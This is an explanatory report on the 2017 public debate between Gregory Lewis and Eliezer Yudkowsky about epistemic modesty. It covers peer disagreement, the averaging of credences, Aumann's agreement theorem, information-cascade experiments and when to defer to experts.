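# Epistemic modesty and trust in one's own exceptional competence: the 2017 debate and the judgment that the AI safety field is incompetent

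## The question and the 2017 exchange

Epistemic modesty is the view that when others disagree with them, people should give their own reasoning little more weight than that of any comparable person, and should defer to those better placed to know. Academic philosophers discuss this topic as "peer disagreement". In the autumn of 2017, the writers Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in public. Their readers came largely from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and from the online "rationalist" community, whose members try to improve how they reason.

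Suppose a retired engineer with no training in economics spends six months reading about the minimum wage and becomes 90% sure that a rise planned in her state will put low-paid workers out of work. She then finds that most of the labour economists who have looked at the plan expect no job losses, and that they already know every argument that convinced her. What should she now believe?

The modest answer is that the amateur should believe roughly what the economists believe. They know her arguments and a great deal more. She would feel just as sure that she had seen the decisive point if she had missed something, and most amateurs who were sure that a whole profession had blundered were themselves mistaken. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) defends a strong version of this view, on which she should, in virtually all cases, give her own conviction no more weight than that of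 one other person who is equally well placed.

Yudkowsky's opposing answer is that the weight of the economists' disagreement depends on facts about economists that she can look into, such as whether the profession rewards its members for being right about this question and how their earlier forecasts turned out. She also knows a good deal about how she reached her own view, and she would be throwing away evidence if she ignored that knowledge because a crank could tell a similar story. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised this position in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Contrarians usually fail where many rivals compete for the same money or fame, because somebody would already have acted on a good idea. They can succeed where bad incentives stop an institution from adopting sensible policies, even when insiders know better. So a blogger might well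 be right that the Bank of Japan is pursuing a foolish policy, but should not be confident that IBM's shares are mispriced.

The two sides agree on more than this contrast suggests. Lewis's opening example is a mother who plans to bet against Google's shares, and Yudkowsky is at least as firm that private investors should not trust their own judgment against a heavily traded market. Lewis also mentions someone who believes that bin collection is on Thursday but sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put their bins out. Hardly anyone would tell that person to ignore the neighbours. They disagree about subjects such as economics, medicine and philosophy, where there are real experts but no market in which those experts would quickly lose money for being wrong.

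### The terms

Both writers rely on a small technical vocabulary. The engineer's case supplies an example of each term.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | A degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1 | Her credence that the rise will cost jobs is 0.9 |
| Epistemic peer | Someone as likely as you to be right on the question at hand | A friend who read the same books with the same care |
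| Epistemic superior | Someone likelier than you to be right on it | An economist with twenty years' work on minimum wages |
| Object level | The question itself, as opposed to the question of who is reliable about it | "What do employers do when wages rise?" |
| Inside view | An estimate made from the details of the particular case | She works out how local restaurants would cut their shifts |
| Outside view | An estimate made from how similar cases or similar people have fared | She asks how often amateurs turn out to be right against economists |
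| Reference class | The group of similar cases from which an outside view takes its rate | Amateurs who dispute a professional consensus |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things happen | Of the things she calls 90% likely, about nine in ten happen |

Some of these are harder to apply than to define. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes an ideal peer as someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you are, who starts from the same basic assumptions. Nobody meets such a person, so calling someone a peer is a judgment that can be wrong. Choosing a reference class also takes judgment. The engineer is an amateur disputing a consensus, but she is also a numerate person who has read for six months, and perhaps someone whose last three disagreements with experts were resolved in her favor. Each description gives a different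 success rate, and the outside view doesn't specify which one to use. Calibration is a narrower virtue than it sounds, since someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how any toss will land.

This report also distinguishes throughout between two kinds of credence. The engineer's credence by her own lights is the probability supported by her own reading of the evidence, before she considers what anyone else thinks. Her all-things-considered credence is the probability she holds after treating other people's views as evidence too. The first might be 0.9 and the second 0.3. A commenter under *In defence of epistemic modesty* traced the distinction to a 2008 discussion of "impressions" versus "beliefs", begun by the software developer Hal Finney.

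A modest person who keeps two credences can still argue for their own view. Lewis recommends that people usually report in public the credence they formed before averaging in other people's opinions, because a group whose members share opinions they have already averaged will count the same evidence several times. His model is the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for unorthodox views on macroeconomic policy but holds that, if somebody made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. Sumner was also one of the bloggers who convinced Yudkowsky that the Bank of Japan's policy was wrong.

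### Who wrote what, and when

Yudkowsky is himself such an outsider. He dropped out of high school, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and posed several of the early research problems in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very popular fan fiction. Lewis had estimated how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career, and in 2017 he was working on biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe. When he posted his essay to the rationalist forum LessWrong, he signed it Thrasymachus, after the blustering character whom Socrates defeats early in Plato's *Republic*, and explained the choice as self-effacement.

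Yudkowsky posted "Inadequacy and Modesty", the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on 28 October 2017. Lewis's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. It is very long and thanks ten people for their discussion and criticism, so he is very unlikely to have written it as a reply. According to MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter*, two chapters were online by 3 November and the others were to follow over two weeks. The fifth, *Blind Empiricism*, came out on 12 November. "Against Modest Epistemology" followed it and contains Yudkowsky's main attack on modesty, including a formal statement of the view that he calls Rule M. The complete book went on sale on 16 November.

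Yudkowsky wrote most of *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue that supplements the book, in 2014 and revised it for publication in 2017. The sceptic in it, a character named Pat Modesto, is therefore not based on Lewis.

Yudkowsky and Lewis also mean slightly different things by modesty. Yudkowsky applies the word to a family of positions with similar motives. His extreme example is Finney, who proposed to adopt the average opinion of humanity unless he had good reason not to. Lewis wants people to follow an idealised consensus of experts, which often gives a different answer, so an objection to Finney's rule may not apply to his. Still, Lewis's essay plainly defends the kind of extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks, though one reader reported never having met it. Commenting under the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, that reader agreed with its advice to judge case by case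 whether experts are likely to have missed something, but thought the advice fairly obvious.

In the comments under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis answered a reader who sided with Yudkowsky, and reduced the opposing view to two claims. The first is that in a reasonably large number of cases, the apparent experts are so badly placed to find the truth that a sensible outsider could do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which cases these are. He granted that if both claims hold, people may bet confidently against the experts in those cases; if either fails, deference is the better policy. This is a fair way to divide the question. The second claim is harder to support, because many people accept that some fields are in a bad way but far fewer have shown that they can identify those fields in advance.

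*Inadequate Equilibria* mostly tries to give that second claim a method. Economists think that a clever individual should doubt any apparent bargain in an efficient market, and the book examines how far the same doubt should extend to medicine, research or government. Although the book is not about AI, MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) ranked it among the institute's most important nontechnical publications, because it explained background ideas MIRI used to judge whether a project or research programme was promising.

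Less than five years later, Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI ruin* on 5 June, listing his reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe. One was his claim that the field of AI safety, which he had helped to start, was making no meaningful progress. Many of the people best qualified to dispute this claim belong to that field.

### Humility, modesty and manners

Many writers use "humility" and "modesty" interchangeably. An article in The Philosopher gives "open-mindedness", "epistemic modesty" and "intellectual humility" as competing names for openness to the possibility that you are wrong. But Yudkowsky uses "humility" to mean avoiding overconfidence, which he favours, and "modesty" to mean a rule about whose reasoning to trust, which he opposes.

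Suppose the engineer reviews her old predictions, finds that the things she called 90% likely happened only three times in four, and lowers her credence to 0.75. This is humility, because she is using her own record to correct a particular fault. If she instead lowers it to the economists' figure because they are economists, she is following modesty. She could do either without the other, and a person who defers to experts on everything may still be far too confident about who the experts are.

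Humility in this sense also means avoiding underconfidence. LessWrong's *Humility* page treats overconfidence and underconfidence as errors, and neither as worse before the facts are known. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2006 with the example of a student who is advised to study harder and replies that it wouldn't help, because they aren't one of the smart kids. The student sounds humble but avoids testing their low opinion of their own ability.

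Politeness about one's abilities is a separate matter, because it governs what people say rather than what they believe. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky portrays his younger self as privately hoping that his story will do something no earlier fiction has done. He avoids the subject because other people start using the word "arrogance", but his estimate of the book doesn't change. Lewis isn't concerned with manners either. He complains that rationalists and effective altruists combine too much confidence with too little understanding, and he explicitly denies asking them to defer to status. Yudkowsky suspects that feelings about status explain much of modesty's appeal, but he raises this in a later chapter, after arguing against the rule itself.

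### Believing, trying and persuading

The question "Who are you to disagree with the experts?" combines at least three others: may I believe that I am right, may I try, and should other people believe me? *Hero Licensing* is useful because its hero gives these questions different answers. In the dialogue, set in 2010, Yudkowsky's younger self has just begun his Harry Potter story. A masked stranger describes a future in which it becomes the most reviewed of more than 500,000 stories on its site, and asks him how likely an outcome at least that good is. He says about 10%. Pat, who knows the world of fan fiction far better, considers 0.1% extremely generous.

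So the young author does not expect to succeed on that scale; he gives himself a one-in-ten chance. He keeps writing because the work takes little effort and even that chance is well worth having. He admits that he does not know what he could say to Pat before he has a book to show. But he objects to Pat's demand for what Yudkowsky calls a hero licence, meaning proof of standing that a person must produce before attempting, or even predicting, an unusual success.

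Lewis and Yudkowsky barely disagree about trying out unorthodox ideas. Lewis allows in his comments that it may be worth acting as if an unorthodox impression were correct, and working on it further, because this might turn up something important. He only asks that the person keep deferring to the experts about what to believe.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the other two questions have the same answer. Lewis thinks they very nearly do. A neutral outsider who learns that two equally reliable people disagree has no reason to favour either one, and Lewis argues that each of the two should reach the outsider's conclusion, since the truth does not depend on which of them you are. Yudkowsky thinks that people can have evidence about their own reasoning, such as hours of practice or a record of past bets, that an outsider has not seen or has no reason to trust. In his view, the author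 may be right to say 10% even though he has nothing yet that would persuade Pat.

The distinction affects what kind of evidence a claim needs. It can be reasonable to write a novel with a 10% chance of success, because an author who fails has lost only some evenings. Someone who announces that a research field cannot recognise progress is asking other people to believe it, and those who do may change their careers or move their money. The reasons that justify attempting the novel are therefore not enough to justify the announcement.

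## The case for deferring to peers and experts

Lewis argues that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any one other peer, which goes well beyond the ordinary advice to listen to experts. If she is one of twenty people equally well placed to judge a question, she would therefore give her own view a twentieth of the total weight in deciding what to believe.

Lewis defends this both as an account of ideal reasoning and as a working rule. Under the rule, you find the group of people who plausibly know most about the question and, if they agree, you believe what they believe. If they disagree, you hold no confident view, however clear the matter looks to you.

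### Adam, Beatrice and the oak

The argument starts with the simplest case of disagreement, in which two perfect peers, Adam and Beatrice, consider whether a tree is an oak. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak, and Beatrice has 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, knows only these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. Lewis thinks Oliver should settle on 0.6, because he has no reason to favour either of them.

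Adam and Beatrice know everything about their own reliability that Oliver knows. Adam cannot see why the shape of the leaves doesn't sway Beatrice, and she cannot see why it sways him. Since they are peers, each is equally likely to be the one missing something. The right credence on a given body of evidence should not depend on who one is, so Lewis concludes that both should move to 0.6 as well.

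The benefit is easy to calculate. A common score for a credence is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better.

| Credence | Score if it is an oak | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Beatrice's 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One of the two, picked at random (expected score) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The average, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

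Averaging the two credences beats picking one at random by 0.04 whether or not the tree is an oak, because the advantage always equals the square of half the gap between the credences, here 0.2 squared. Oliver can therefore be sure of the advantage without learning more about trees.

In each column, though, one of the two people beats the average. Adam does better if the tree is an oak, and Beatrice does better if it isn't. Lewis imagines the pair having the same argument over ten thousand trees. On some of these, Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. If more than 70% of those trees are oaks, Adam would have scored better on them by sticking to 0.8, and if fewer are, by moving to 0.6. If he regards Beatrice as a peer, he has no reason to expect more than 70% to be oaks. The arithmetic is sound, so almost the only thing left to dispute is whether she is a peer.

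Lewis adds that Oliver could profit from the disagreement. He could buy from Beatrice, for 45p, a ticket that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, and sell it to Adam for 75p. He keeps 30p whatever the tree turns out to be. The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) make the general point in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that a group can avoid combinations of bets that are certain to lose only if all its members offer the same odds. This is weaker support for deferring to peers than it looks. Adam and Beatrice lose 30p between them, but one of them comes out ahead, so the combined loss matters only if they share their money. They could also prevent Oliver's guaranteed profit by agreeing on any probability, including 0.5 or 0.75. The betting argument is therefore a reason to agree on some probability, but only the symmetry between the two peers is a reason to choose 0.6.

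Adam may feel that averaging would throw away what he knows about leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects the leaves, because a credence summarizes everything its owner considers relevant to the question. Suppose Adam accepts 0.6 and then raises it to 0.7 because the leaves still look decisive to him. He has in effect given himself three quarters of the weight and Beatrice one quarter. He has also counted the leaves twice, first in his own credence and again when he adjusted the average.

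### When the midpoint is the wrong answer

Compression loses information, and sometimes that information is important. Lewis repeats an example from Hal Finney in which two coins land out of sight. You learn that the first came up heads, and another person learns that the second did. You each report a credence of 1/2 that both are heads, so the average is also 1/2. But either of you would have reported zero after learning of a tail, so each of you can infer that the other learned of a head, and you should both now be certain that both coins are heads.

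Averaging credences can also give the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose two equally good doctors each start with a credence of 0.5 that a patient has an infection. They run separate tests, and each moves to 0.7. Averaging leaves them at 0.7, although two independent pieces of evidence now point in the same direction. The correct calculation uses odds. A credence of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, so each test multiplied the initial even odds by 7/3. Together the tests give odds of 49 to 9, which is a credence of about 0.84. An average can never exceed the highest credence in it. If the tests had instead moved the doctors to 0.95 and 0.9, averaging would lower the first doctor's credence to 0.925, when it should rise above 0.99.

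Multiplying the odds would be a mistake for Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed everything and base their credences on the same leaves. Most real disputants share some of their evidence, so the best rule for them falls somewhere between averaging and multiplying. Lewis grants that straight averaging is not exactly right and expects a more precise rule to give much the same results. That is plausible where people have pooled their evidence, but the medical case shows how large the difference can be where they haven't. His central claim still holds, because in both the coin case and the medical case the other person's credence counts exactly as much as one's own, and someone who ignored it would do at best as well as someone who averaged.

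### Aumann's theorem

The coins also illustrate a theorem from game theory. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors and revise them by Bayes' theorem, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person would assign before receiving any particular evidence, a posterior is the probability after it, and Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for getting from one to the other. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

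Cowen and Hanson explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speeding away and estimate its age. They suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate is five years and Mary's is three. John may have had a clear view in some of the situations that fit this common knowledge and a good memory for models in others, but his estimate is five in all of them. So if he forgot everything except that he was in one of these situations, his estimate would still be five, since the average of cases that all give five is five. By the same reasoning, Mary's would still be three. But the two would then have the same information, and people with the same priors and the same information must give the same estimate. So if John and Mary have the same priors, it cannot be common knowledge that their estimates differ.

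Aumann's result requires the two people to agree, but it doesn't specify which estimate they will agree on. The people with the coins, for example, both began at 1/2 and ended at 1. A conversation between such reasoners also wouldn't look much like an argument. As Cowen and Hanson explain, Mary could never predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below the one she had just given. Real people can easily predict this. If John has said six years and Mary replies three, she can be fairly sure that his next figure will be more than three.

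Nobody meets Aumann's conditions exactly, so much of the later work concerns how far they can be relaxed. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that agents with a common prior can nearly agree after a conversation of reasonable length, using calculations they can carry out efficiently. Cowen and Hanson collect further results. If two people are nearly certain that they are both honest and have heard each other correctly, their estimates can differ only slightly. The argument also extends to people with badly biased minds, as long as each has a "rational core" that handles the rest of the mind as a good chief executive handles reports from unreliable staff.

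Without the assumption of a common prior, two people can disagree forever without either making an error of calculation, and theorists do not agree on which differences in priors are rational. Cowen and Hanson instead ask which differences people themselves approve of. They suggest that much ordinary disagreement comes from a prior belief, held without much evidence, that one reasons better than others. People complain about this kind of belief when they see it in somebody else, such as a manager who picks himself to give an important sales presentation. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. By this they mean that disputants break a standard they hold others to, usually without noticing, not that they lie. In their acknowledgements they thank both Finney and Yudkowsky for comments, so Yudkowsky had met this argument thirteen years before he published his book.

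Aumann's theorem is conditional, which limits how far it applies to the retired engineer and the economists. If two people knowingly disagree, at least one of his assumptions has failed, but the theorem does not identify which assumption or which person is responsible. Mary may be listening properly while John is not adjusting to what she tells him, in which case the theorem gives her no reason to move towards him. Cowen and Hanson do draw a conclusion about people, but only tentatively, based on what they take to be widely recognised facts about disagreement and on what people's complaints about one another seem to imply.

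Hanson moved to an intermediate position after rereading Yudkowsky's book. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he describes his wife waking in the night and telling him that he is snoring, which he denies while half asleep. She can reasonably keep believing he was snoring, because she knows how a half-asleep mind fails and knows that she is awake. Hanson argues that someone with no more expertise than others should reject a consensus only if they can identify a comparably strong fault in how most people think about the topic. Noticing more biases in your opponents than in yourself is not enough, since you would expect to notice that even if you were equally biased in a different way. As a check, he proposes asking whether you reliably defer to people who do better than you on your own favourite tests of intelligence and rationality.

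### What a crowd's average is worth

Lewis's case grows stronger as the number of peers increases. He compares human judgment to a cheap thermometer, which gives a better answer if you take several readings. When people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average is usually closer to the true number than nearly all the individual guesses. If the guesses scatter around the right answer and the errors are independent, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of guesses, so averaging ten guesses reduces it to about a third and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth.

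The benefit of averaging people's guesses depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each guess has a typical error of s, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that one person's error is no guide to another's and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average of n guesses, which is the square of its typical error, is then s²(r + (1 − r)/n). As n grows, this variance approaches s²r. The table gives the typical error of the average when each person's typical error is 10.

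| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people together are about as accurate as three independent ones, and another 9,900 add almost nothing. Members of a profession can easily make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same textbooks, work from the same data and read each other's papers. Agreement among ninety per cent of specialists may therefore be much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

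Correlation between experts' errors also qualifies the thesis that your own view should count no more than one other peer's. Imagine 99 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one outsider who is as accurate as each of them but whose errors are independent of theirs. In the weighted average with the smallest expected error, the outsider gets about 23% of the weight, compared with 1% if everyone counted equally. Independent thinkers can therefore sometimes justify giving their own view extra weight, but few meet the conditions. The outsider has to be as accurate as an expert, and she has to know that her errors are independent of the experts'. Someone who learned economics from economists' books will often fail to meet either condition.

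### How a crowd can copy itself

People's errors become most strongly correlated when they copy one another. In what economists call an "information cascade", people sensibly set aside their own evidence and follow those who went before them. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced cascades with two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn A were labeled "a", and two thirds of those in urn B were labeled "b". The experimenters picked one urn at random without revealing which. Six participants then took turns. Each privately saw one ball from the urn and publicly guessed which urn it was, earning money for a correct guess. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but never learned which balls the earlier participants had seen.

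Suppose the first two people both announce A and the third draws a "b" ball. If she assumes that the others reported what they drew, she has two "a" balls against one "b", which makes urn A twice as likely as urn B. She should announce A. But she would also have announced A after drawing an "a", so the fourth person learns nothing from her guess. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in, so no guess after the second adds to what the group knows, however many people join.

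Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most rounds where earlier announcements made it rational to follow the crowd. If everyone reasons perfectly, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own ball, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn, no matter how many people take a turn. If a hundred people instead showed each other the balls they drew, they would pick the wrong urn less than once in a thousand rounds.

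Real participants follow the crowd less than this. In Anderson and Holt's data, people whose ball contradicted a cascade went against the crowd more than a quarter of the time. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran longer queues of 20 or 40 people for *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, and at least one person broke a cascade in 297 of their 322 sequences. On average, 84% of those who broke a cascade held private evidence against it. When the group then switched answers, it moved from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse.

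People who resist the crowd usually do worse as a result. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. He found that the average participant abandoned her own evidence only when the odds that it was misleading were above two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, reanalysed a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions and found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the participants' private evidence from the data, whereas the comment used the true values set by the experimenters. On average, participants switched once following the others had a 61% chance of being right, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When they should have followed others, they still earned 87% of what they would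 have earned from the best choice.

These experiments support Lewis's claim that people favour their own evidence. Participants did so somewhat, even though everyone's evidence was equally good by design. But the experiments also complicate his advice, because the participants who trusted their own ball too much were the ones who gave everyone else new information.

### "How are you better?"

The argument so far assumes that everyone is a peer. When other people are more likely to be right, Lewis gives their views more weight. He compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock, because checking the sundial adds effectively nothing once you have read the clock.

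The comparison exaggerates if the gap is small. When errors are independent, the best weight for each opinion is inversely proportional to the variance of its error. An expert whose typical error is half yours should get four times your weight, or 80% against your 20%. If your typical error is 10 and the expert's is 5, the combination has a typical error of about 4.5, so your opinion still helps a little. With ten such experts whose errors are independent, your share falls to about 2%. Lewis has the case of many experts in mind, because on most serious subjects a fairly large group of clever people has spent years on the question and published the results.

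Lewis especially criticises people who think that one simple argument settles a dispute among experts. Introductory economics suggests that a minimum wage must reduce employment, because an employer won't pay someone more than their work is worth. Yet he cites a poll of 38 American economists, all of whom presumably knew this argument, who divided fairly evenly on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. If they are split, several months of private study do not qualify an amateur to settle the question. An outsider who had counted the economists on each side would barely adjust their estimate on learning that one more amateur had taken a side, and you should give your own view no more weight than that if you are the amateur.

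People who reject a consensus usually have an explanation of what has gone wrong with the experts. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If the retired engineer points out that economists forecast badly, but her own forecasts have been no better, she has only removed one of their advantages, and they still know far more about labour markets. If she complains that politics distorts their judgment, she has to explain why it doesn't distort hers. Even if she finds a fault that only they have, such as the pressure to publish striking results, she may still be less accurate than they are on balance. Lewis observes that even a drug company bent on producing favourable trials will find this easier if the drug works. And if she discredited academic economists altogether, policy analysts outside the universities might have thought about minimum wages for longer than she has and not share her certainty.

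Lewis adds that most cranks can explain why the mainstream ignores them, so having such an explanation does little to set the engineer apart. His question is a good one because answering it requires comparing the experts with a rival, not just criticizing them. The engineer might answer that the whole field has gone wrong. Lewis accepts that this can happen, though he thinks it happens less often than his opponents suppose. The engineer might also cite the economists' supposed mistake about this very policy as evidence that they are unreliable. The Independence principle would forbid this, but philosophers dispute whether it is allowed.

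She might instead have something the economists have not seen, such as new data from local restaurants. Lewis then wants her credence to match her best forecast of what economists would believe after seeing it, with some discount because people grow fond of their own discoveries. The natural test is to show it to them. He passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion of a bet, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. If the expert's opinion moves substantially towards the contrarian's, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the contrarian does. This is cheap and forces the contrarian to make a definite prediction. However, it measures persuasion, so a contrarian with a correct argument would lose the bet in a field whose members are slow to accept it. Lewis finds it suspiciously convenient when people explain a failure to persuade in this way, and he is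 probably right about most of them.

Deference also requires deciding who the experts are. Lewis borrows a hard case from the engineer Eric Drexler. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would mostly have denied that anyone would soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the Manhattan Project's physicists would have said the opposite. Religion is a harder case, because most people believe in God and most philosophers don't, but most philosophers of religion do. Lewis discounts the general public because people mostly don't form their religious beliefs independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. His resulting credence that God exists is about 0.1.

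For such cases he recommends checking indirect signs, such as whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or which group a third party with access to both decided to trust. He admits that sorting this out can come close to judging the question itself. He also accepts that nobody can start from deference alone, since you need some views of your own before you can recognise an expert. He compares this to scientific instruments, which now supply much of our knowledge of nature, although people first had to trust their senses to build them.

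### Does modesty refute itself?

Modesty is itself a disputed philosophical thesis. Lewis reports that only a minority of epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) and of his more intelligent friends hold views like his. By his own rule, he should therefore mostly disbelieve the rule. But if he gives modesty a credence of, say, 0.15, he has little reason to defer to the philosophers about it. He then returns to his own arguments, which favour modesty, and modesty again requires him to defer to the philosophers.

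The philosopher Adam Elga, who coined the name "equal weight view" for the idea that peers deserve the same weight as oneself, revised his position because of this difficulty. "How to Disagree about How to Disagree" (2010) compares a rule for forming beliefs to a magazine that reviews both consumer goods and other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also tells readers to trust a rival that recommends a different one, readers cannot follow both pieces of advice. To avoid such conflicts, the magazine has to rank itself first. Elga argued that every fundamental rule for forming beliefs needs a similar exemption, whether or not it favours deference, so people who defer to their peers about everything else can keep the rule itself without special pleading.

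Lewis adopts much the same exemption, under which people should be modest about everything except the rules about modesty, and admits that it is inelegant. He adds that his critics may be arguing that people are entitled to keep their opinions after a disagreement, which could be true even if keeping them makes people less accurate. He also argues that milder forms of deference face the same circularity, and that the only views that avoid it are those on which disagreement never matters. Someone who held such a view would still believe that the bins are collected on Thursday after seeing that all the neighbours had put theirs out on Tuesday.

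The objection leaves Lewis's practical claim largely intact, because circularity in the theory does not make deferential people any worse at identifying oaks. But it somewhat weakens his case, because Elga's defence fits a rule that somebody treats as fundamental, whereas Lewis recommends modesty mainly because he expects it to make people more accurate. Specialists have opinions on whether it does, and he sets those opinions aside on the basis of what he calls his limited reading. The retired engineer did much the same with the economists. Lewis's exception does not justify others, but an opponent may fairly ask what makes it acceptable.

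### Who would make the discoveries?

If everyone deferred, the consensus would soon be no more accurate than one person's guess. Suppose a hundred people estimate a quantity in turn. Each would have a typical error of 10 if they guessed independently, but everyone after the first repeats the average so far. All hundred then give the first person's answer, with a typical error of 10, whereas the average of a hundred independent guesses would have a typical error of 1.

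Partial deference causes a milder version of the problem, which Lewis illustrates with the oak. Beatrice, whose own reading was 0.4, averages it with Adam's 0.8 and announces 0.6. Charlie's own reading is also 0.4. If he averages it with the two announced figures, 0.8 and 0.6, he gets 0.6 instead of 0.53, the average of the three original readings, because he has counted Adam's reading one and a half times.

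Lewis's two credences solve this. Beatrice announces 0.4, the credence she reached by her own lights, and uses 0.6 to make decisions. Charlie can then do the calculation correctly, and each of them still has a reason to examine the tree. Sumner (2016), in *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets*, calls his own version of this a "worker ant" role. He tries to nudge the profession towards the truth, although when he views the disagreement from a distance, he sees no objective reason to favour his view over that of Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate who disagrees with him.

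One reader found this very strange, since a person who sees no reason to favour his own view apparently shouldn't hold it. Lewis replied that Sumner needn't hold it in the relevant sense. He can report how the evidence looks to him and still, if forced to give his best guess, choose something between his theory and Krugman's. This is consistent, but Lewis acknowledges that most people may not be able to do it. Few researchers would devote their lives to a theory they thought was probably a dead end, and those who do groundbreaking work may have to be overconfident. Cowen and Hanson, citing the philosopher Philip Kitcher among others, similarly argue that scientists who are unreasonably optimistic about their own projects may work harder and so advance knowledge. Lewis regards this overconfidence as a problem the community should manage, by letting such people generate ideas and leaving more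 sober colleagues to evaluate them.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied a related problem with computer simulations of scientific communities. In a typical version, doctors choose between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better to her and sees the results of the colleagues she is connected to. If all the doctors see each other's results, an unlucky early run can persuade them all to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor sees only a few colleagues' results, the community learns more slowly but settles on the better treatment more often. Zollman found that stubborn initial opinions could have the same benefit, but a community with both stubborn members and few connections did badly because its members stuck to their different treatments for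 too long.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that fewer connections are an advantage only when the problem is hard, for instance when the treatments differ very little and the community is small. Even then, the simulations support variety in what researchers test, and this is compatible with Lewis's view of what they should believe. The stubborn doctors help because they keep using the new treatment and recording the results. A hospital could get the same data by randomly assigning some patients to that treatment, whatever its doctors thought of it.

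## The case against modesty as a general rule

Yudkowsky agrees with Lewis about true peers. In "Against Modest Epistemology" he accepts that if two people trust each other's judgment, fully understand each other's reasons and still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. But he denies that people should therefore treat one another as peers by default.

Yudkowsky's alternative starts from how he would design a brain if he knew its reasoning would have flaws. He would have it spend most of its time on object-level questions, such as what Japan's interest rates should be, and less on how reliable it and other people are. It would predict how accurate each person will be, record what happens, and correct the prediction. It would also be even-handed, so if it made excuses for a bad plan last Tuesday, it would expect to do the same this Tuesday. It would have to do all this with its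 own flawed judgment, because it has no other. Yudkowsky therefore treats how far to trust economists as an ordinary factual question, which the retired engineer can investigate much as she investigates wages.

### What if a crackpot said the same thing?

Yudkowsky once pressed a defender of modesty to state the view formally. The defender suggested treating each brain as a black box that receives signals, which are its owner's opinions. On this view, everyone got their box at random, so nobody may start by assuming theirs is better than average.

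Yudkowsky answered that he never started with that assumption. He learned Bayes's theorem and noticed when other people broke it. He read about sunk costs, money or effort already spent that people wrongly treat as a reason to carry on, and practised giving up bad ideas sooner. After this work he expects to do somewhat better than people who haven't done it. Even if equality is the right starting assumption, people can learn more about the boxes by watching how they perform.

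Defenders of modesty usually reply that any crackpot could tell a similar story. The blogger Ozy Brennan wrote this reply as a dialogue, in which the first speaker claims to have discovered how to take over the world with a toothpick and the power of the mind. The second objects that nobody has ever done this. The first says that those who failed were irrational, and the second answers that they thought they were rational too. When the first says, "The difference is that I'm right," the second points out that they also thought that.

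Yudkowsky's main answer is Flon's Law, a saying among programmers that no language will ever make it even slightly difficult to write bad code. He thinks the same is true of advice about reasoning. Any such advice leaves room for judgment, so a crackpot can always twist the advice to be modest, or ignore it. Rules designed to restrain him therefore make careful people reason worse without improving his own reasoning.

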